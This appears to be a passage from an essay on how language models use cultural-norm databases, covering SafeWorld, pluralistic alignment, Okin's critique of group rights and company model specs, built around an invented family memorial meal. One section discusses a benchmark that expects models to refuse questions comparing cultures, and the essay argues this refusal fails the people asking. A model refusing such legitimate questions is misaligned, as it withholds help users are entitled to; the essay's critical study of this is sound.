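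The page also calls CultureBank "community-driven", which could mislead readers. Online communities supplied the comments, but the researchers and their software decided what the entries would say. A South African who objected to the entry about South Africans' frustration with calculating prices and taxes couldn't learn from the page whom to ask for a correction, what evidence would be enough or how anyone who had already copied the entry would find out about the correction.

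Mango and CCKG would be hard to correct even with a good complaints procedure, because language models generated their statements and a maintainer would have no original source to check an objection against. Tonga and colleagues sensibly warn about using CCKG in products, but a warning in a paper doesn't help someone who comes across one of CCKG's claims in a chatbot's answer.

A few researchers can't reasonably run an appeals board for the whole world, but some of the measures that other projects use take little effort. A team could give each entry a permanent identifier, number its releases, name a contact person and publish the objections it receives along with its replies. It could also mark an entry as disputed while it looks for better evidence. If the team stopped maintaining the collection, it could post a dated notice to warn developers that nobody was handling complaints any more.

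Deciding whose objection counts is much harder. The Passamaquoddy have their own government and cultural institutions, which can approve a label on the community's behalf. No comparable body represents people who eat in Japanese restaurants. The national tourism organisation could comment on JP-3, but its job is to advise visitors, and a waiter in Osaka might disagree with it. UNESCO avoids the problem by letting only states nominate a practice, which leaves out groups such as the Berbers. Accepting objections from anyone who claims to belong to the group would give more of the people described a say, but a few determined campaigners could pose as a large number of people.

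## Should a model follow a norm because a database records it?

Suppose an editor settles JP-3 with a good survey showing that waiters in Japan find tips rude. The entry is then true, but it only describes what people in Japan think, so a model still needs a reason to tell a visitor not to tip. That reason is easy to supply for tipping, because most visitors don't want to offend anyone. The gap between describing a norm and advising someone to follow it matters more when following the norm makes life harder for someone else present.

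### Doing, expecting and approving

An entry about a custom could mean that most people in a group do something, that they expect it of one another, or that it ought to be done. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms connects the first two claims. She and Sontuoso explain in *Game theoretic accounts of norms* that people prefer to follow a social norm provided they believe both that others will follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation).

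The two expectations can conflict. Bicchieri and Xiao (2008) give the example of systemic corruption, where people may expect officials to take bribes and also believe that everyone disapproves. The entry "Officials take bribes" could be true of such a place, but it would be bad advice for a new official.

Many entries support less than they seem to. US-1 rests on a survey of what diners do, so it supports only a claim about behaviour. The norms in CultureRL's list came from people's own opinions in the World Values Survey, which are not the same as what they think others expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a view that people's beliefs about what is right match their behaviour only if they prefer to conform when others do and believe that others will. Suppose most women in a village privately dislike a custom, but each believes the others insist on it.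 A survey of opinions would then correctly show that most disapprove, while a survey of practice would correctly show that all comply.

None of these surveys can show that anyone ought to follow the custom. A model needs another premise to get from "people here expect this" to "you should do it". The user often supplies one by asking how to avoid giving offence. The model can then answer, "If you don't want to offend your hosts, do this", without endorsing the custom.

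A stronger premise is that people should follow local norms unless they have a good reason not to. This is a moral claim, and developers can build it into a model without stating it. CultureRL, for example, penalised every answer that contradicted a recorded norm.

### One family meal, five answers

The stronger premise matters in this invented case. A man writes, "My fiancée's family is holding a memorial meal for her grandfather. How should I behave?" The knowledge base's entry for the family's region, based on interviews with heads of households, records that women cook and serve at memorial meals and eat after the men have finished. The entry doesn't mention that some of the women are proud of running the meal, while others would much rather sit down with everyone else.

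| Position | What the model tells him | What the entry would have to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the local norm | Sit with the men and let the women serve you | The place, setting and date, and evidence that people expect this and don't merely do it |
| Defer within a floor of human rights | The same, unless someone is under threat or suffering serious harm | Whether women can refuse, and what happens to them if they do |
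| Present the range of views | Many families keep this custom, some now eat together, and the women themselves disagree about it | Each view, who holds it and roughly how many people that is |
| Follow the user's stated preference | If you want to avoid a scene, sit down. If you want to help, offer to carry dishes before the meal | How people react to different departures from the custom |
| Let the described community decide | Whatever account the community has approved for guests, or nothing if it has approved none | Who approved the account, and whether the women took part |

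### Deferring to custom, and to law

The best argument for deferring to the database is that a model trained largely on Western text is a poor judge of other cultures' norms, just as a guest at his first family memorial is in no position to rearrange the seating. A model also repeats its judgement to everyone who asks, so its prejudice would affect far more families than one tactless guest could.

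*SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this position. It defines cultural safety as an environment in which people are spiritually, socially, emotionally and physically safe, and then explains it as adhering to norms. But a woman who eats alone in the kitchen may follow every norm and still not feel socially or emotionally safe.

Local law can also contradict local custom, and SafeWorld has no procedure for such conflicts. Its database lists 7,447 cultural norms and 6,652 laws and policies separately. GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote the test questions from one list or the other, and the method has no step for generating questions in which law and custom conflict.

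The scoring could even discourage a model from mentioning a conflict. Imagine a region where custom leaves land to sons but the law gives daughters an equal share. A father says that he plans to leave a field to his daughter, and the reference answer contains only the custom. An answer that mentions only the custom scores 1 for faithfulness, the share of its claims that match the reference. One that adds the law scores 1/2, although the father badly needs to know about it. (A separate score for factuality would give credit for the law if software could confirm it online.)

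The laws were also checked less thoroughly. Three people from the relevant country reviewed each norm, but the budget didn't cover human reviewers for the laws, so only software checked those. In a pilot test of 50 examples, the software's judgements correlated closely with people's. Still, one example in the paper is doubtful. It says that India's national law prohibits cow slaughter while West Bengal permits it, but India has no national ban, and its states set their own rules.

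SafeWorld also expects models to refuse questions that compare cultures or impose one group's rules on another. This protects groups from outsiders' contempt, but it could fail their own members. Suppose the fiancée's sister asks whether it's fair that she eats last when women in her neighbour's community don't. She is comparing two cultures, so a model that followed the rule would probably refuse to answer. The evidence for refusing a question like hers is thin. When the researchers asked 21 people in eight countries what kinds of response they wanted, only 11 chose all three of the options, one of which was refusal.

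### How high should the floor be?

Requiring norms to meet a minimum standard of human rights deals with the most obvious objection to deference, that some customs are atrocious. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) takes a version of this position. The company wants localised versions of its models to reflect cultural norms and values, but rules out any that would, for example, enable persecution or mass surveillance.

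It is hard to decide where to put the floor. If it rules out only things like slavery and torture, it doesn't affect the memorial meal or almost any other question of etiquette. But under the UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women, states should work towards eliminating customs based on the idea that either sex is inferior. A model that applied this standard to everyday life might have to object to the meal and to many weddings and religious services.

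A low floor seems the better choice, because a model knows so little about any particular family. But it can only be part of a policy, because nearly all ordinary cases need some other rule. The table also shows that applying it takes information that cultural entries rarely contain. For example, how much harm it does to expect a woman to serve a meal depends on whether she could refuse or her family would beat her for refusing.

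### Showing the range of views

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give the standard account of how a model could serve people whose values differ. They distinguish three kinds of pluralism. Overton pluralism takes its name from the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. For a question $x$, this range is

$$W(x) = \{y \in \mathcal{Y} \mid (x, y) \in \mathcal{R}\},$$

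where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible answers and $\mathcal{R}$ contains the pairs in which $y$ is a reasonable answer to $x$. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents everything in $W(x)$. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it.

This suits a question such as whether the custom is fair, because the model doesn't have to take sides and the user sees that people in the region disagree. It helps less when the user has to act, as when a man must decide where to sit on Saturday.

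Much also depends on which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn range of answers can create false balance, and suggest stating how much support each answer has. That helps when a fringe theory competes with strong evidence. But the people burdened by a custom may be a small share of the population, so their views could fall outside the range or appear in the answer as a minor exception to a popular tradition.

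Training a model to give several views is becoming easier. An earlier system combined models for different communities and used another model to summarise their answers, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained one small model to give several views by itself. But this training doesn't determine which views should be in the answer.

Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population $G$ would:

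$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x) = y] = \Pr\nolimits_G[y \mid x].$$

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does, which is useful for simulating a survey but wrong for advice. In the earlier wedding example, 66% of the country said that guests should give money, so the model would tell about a third of users to bring household goods, whichever wedding they were attending. Sorensen and colleagues point out that such a model would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

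### Steering by the culture or by the user?

The third kind, steerable pluralism, means that a model can faithfully reflect a chosen attribute $a$, such as a culture or a set of values. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), cultural alignment is a popular use of steerable pluralism, and personalisation is another. At the memorial meal, these two uses can lead to conflicting advice, and the definition doesn't determine which attribute the model should reflect. If $a$ is the family's region, the model tells the man to sit and wait. If $a$ is his own wish to share the work, it helps him find a tactful way to do so.

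*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes steerable pluralism as emphasising "user sovereignty" and treating the model as a container for values. There is a good case for letting the user choose. He knows the family, he has to live with the consequences, and he can ask his fiancée things that no database records. Letting him choose also limits the power of companies and editors over people's private lives.

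But the choice also affects the women, who aren't the ones asking the model. If the man says he enjoys being waited on, his preference and the recorded norm both support sitting down, and nothing prompts the model to mention anyone else. Following his preference therefore works best if the model also tells him how his choice could affect other people, which he may not have considered.

It can be hard to tell from a model's answers which attribute it is following. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models adopted an organisation's way of making decisions. In one area, models reached the right decision about equally often, even though they differed greatly in how well they had adopted the organisation's approach. Likewise, one model might tell the man to sit down because the norm requires it, and another because he wants to avoid a scene. A test would have to change his stated preference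 to reveal the difference.

### Who speaks for the family?

Letting the community decide is appealing after the earlier cases in which outsiders wrote the entries. Indigenous data governance shows that this can work where a recognised body exists. But members of a community disagree with each other, and the people who speak for it may be the ones who benefit from its customs.

Okin's *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) makes this argument about the rights of minority cultures. It opens with a French dispute of the late 1980s over whether Maghrebi girls could wear headscarves to school. Much of the left defended the girls in the name of diversity and accused opponents of racism. Polygamy among immigrants got little public debate, though it mattered far more to many of the women. When reporters eventually asked some of the wives about it, the wives called polygamy barely tolerable in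 their countries of origin and unbearable in France.

According to Times Higher Education, Okin worried that rights for a group give more power to the elite within it. She wanted women to be fully included in negotiations over such rights, especially younger women, since older women often end up enforcing the custom. Her argument is a serious criticism of the source for the memorial meal entry, because heads of households are mostly men and they eat first.

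Boston Review's *Susan Moller Okin* lists eleven people who responded to the essay. One of them, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, objected to treating women who accept their culture's customs as victims of false consciousness. Another, Bonnie Honig, argued that the same practice can have several meanings, so a veil may confine one woman and help another move more freely in public. Other critics accepted much of the argument but disliked its tone. In another piece with the same title, Okin denies that the question has a simple answer and describes "a real tension" between the two aims.

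The critics are right that the man shouldn't assume the women are oppressed. Some of them may regard the kitchen as theirs and his help as an intrusion. But this doesn't rescue the entry. Both Okin's argument and Parekh's imply that someone should have asked the women, and an average would not be enough. Suppose an editor surveys 100 adults in the region:

| Group | People | Approve of the custom |
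|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 48 |
| Older women | 30 | 27 |
| Younger women | 20 | 5 |
| Everyone | 100 | 80 |

An entry could accurately record that 80% approve of the norm even though three-quarters of the younger women, who may well do most of the serving, object to it. Separate figures for younger women would let a model include their objection in its answer. Those figures wouldn't settle what the man should do, partly because people sometimes give the answer their family expects and can get used to an unfair arrangement.

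If Bicchieri is right that people's willingness to follow a norm depends on what they expect of one another, a chatbot that keeps telling families "women eat after the men" could help keep the custom going. Reporting that many younger women object might weaken it. A model could therefore influence a custom just by describing it accurately.

### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, combined several of these positions. Models were generally supposed to answer moral questions by describing the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But they had to say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. Users and developers could ask for a particular viewpoint instead.

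One of its examples concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why people value jirgas and adds that some rulings have drawn criticism for conflicting with national law or human rights standards. The rejected answer says that modern courts should probably replace them. Unlike SafeWorld, this example shows a model that it should report both custom and law when they diverge.

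The 2025 document also told models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This sensibly guards against false balance, but it could leave very little space for the objections of the younger women at the meal. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* adds that localising ChatGPT may change its language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. Under this policy, ChatGPT could not quietly leave out the women's objections to spare a government embarrassment. If a law required the omission, ChatGPT would have to tell the user what kind of information was missing and why.

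OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that this version keeps objectivity as a default and that models shouldn't adopt a viewpoint just because they guess that the user holds it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version also adds a default about following relevant social norms, and models should attend to the circumstances of the people affected.

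At the memorial meal, those two instructions could conflict: the norm favours letting the women serve, while attention to the people affected might favour helping them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. But a passage Mowshowitz quotes offers some guidance. It allows a model to raise consequences the user may have overlooked, but not to treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

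The equivalent document for Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic calls the final authority on its vision for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Relying on character leaves more to judgement, which could help with a family that no rule covers, but it also makes the model's answer harder to predict.

A good answer to the man in the example would probably describe the custom as something many families in the region expect, without telling him he ought to follow it. It would mention that the information comes from heads of households and that the women may see things differently. It would also suggest that he ask his fiancée before the meal, since she is likely to know who would welcome help and who would be mortified by it.
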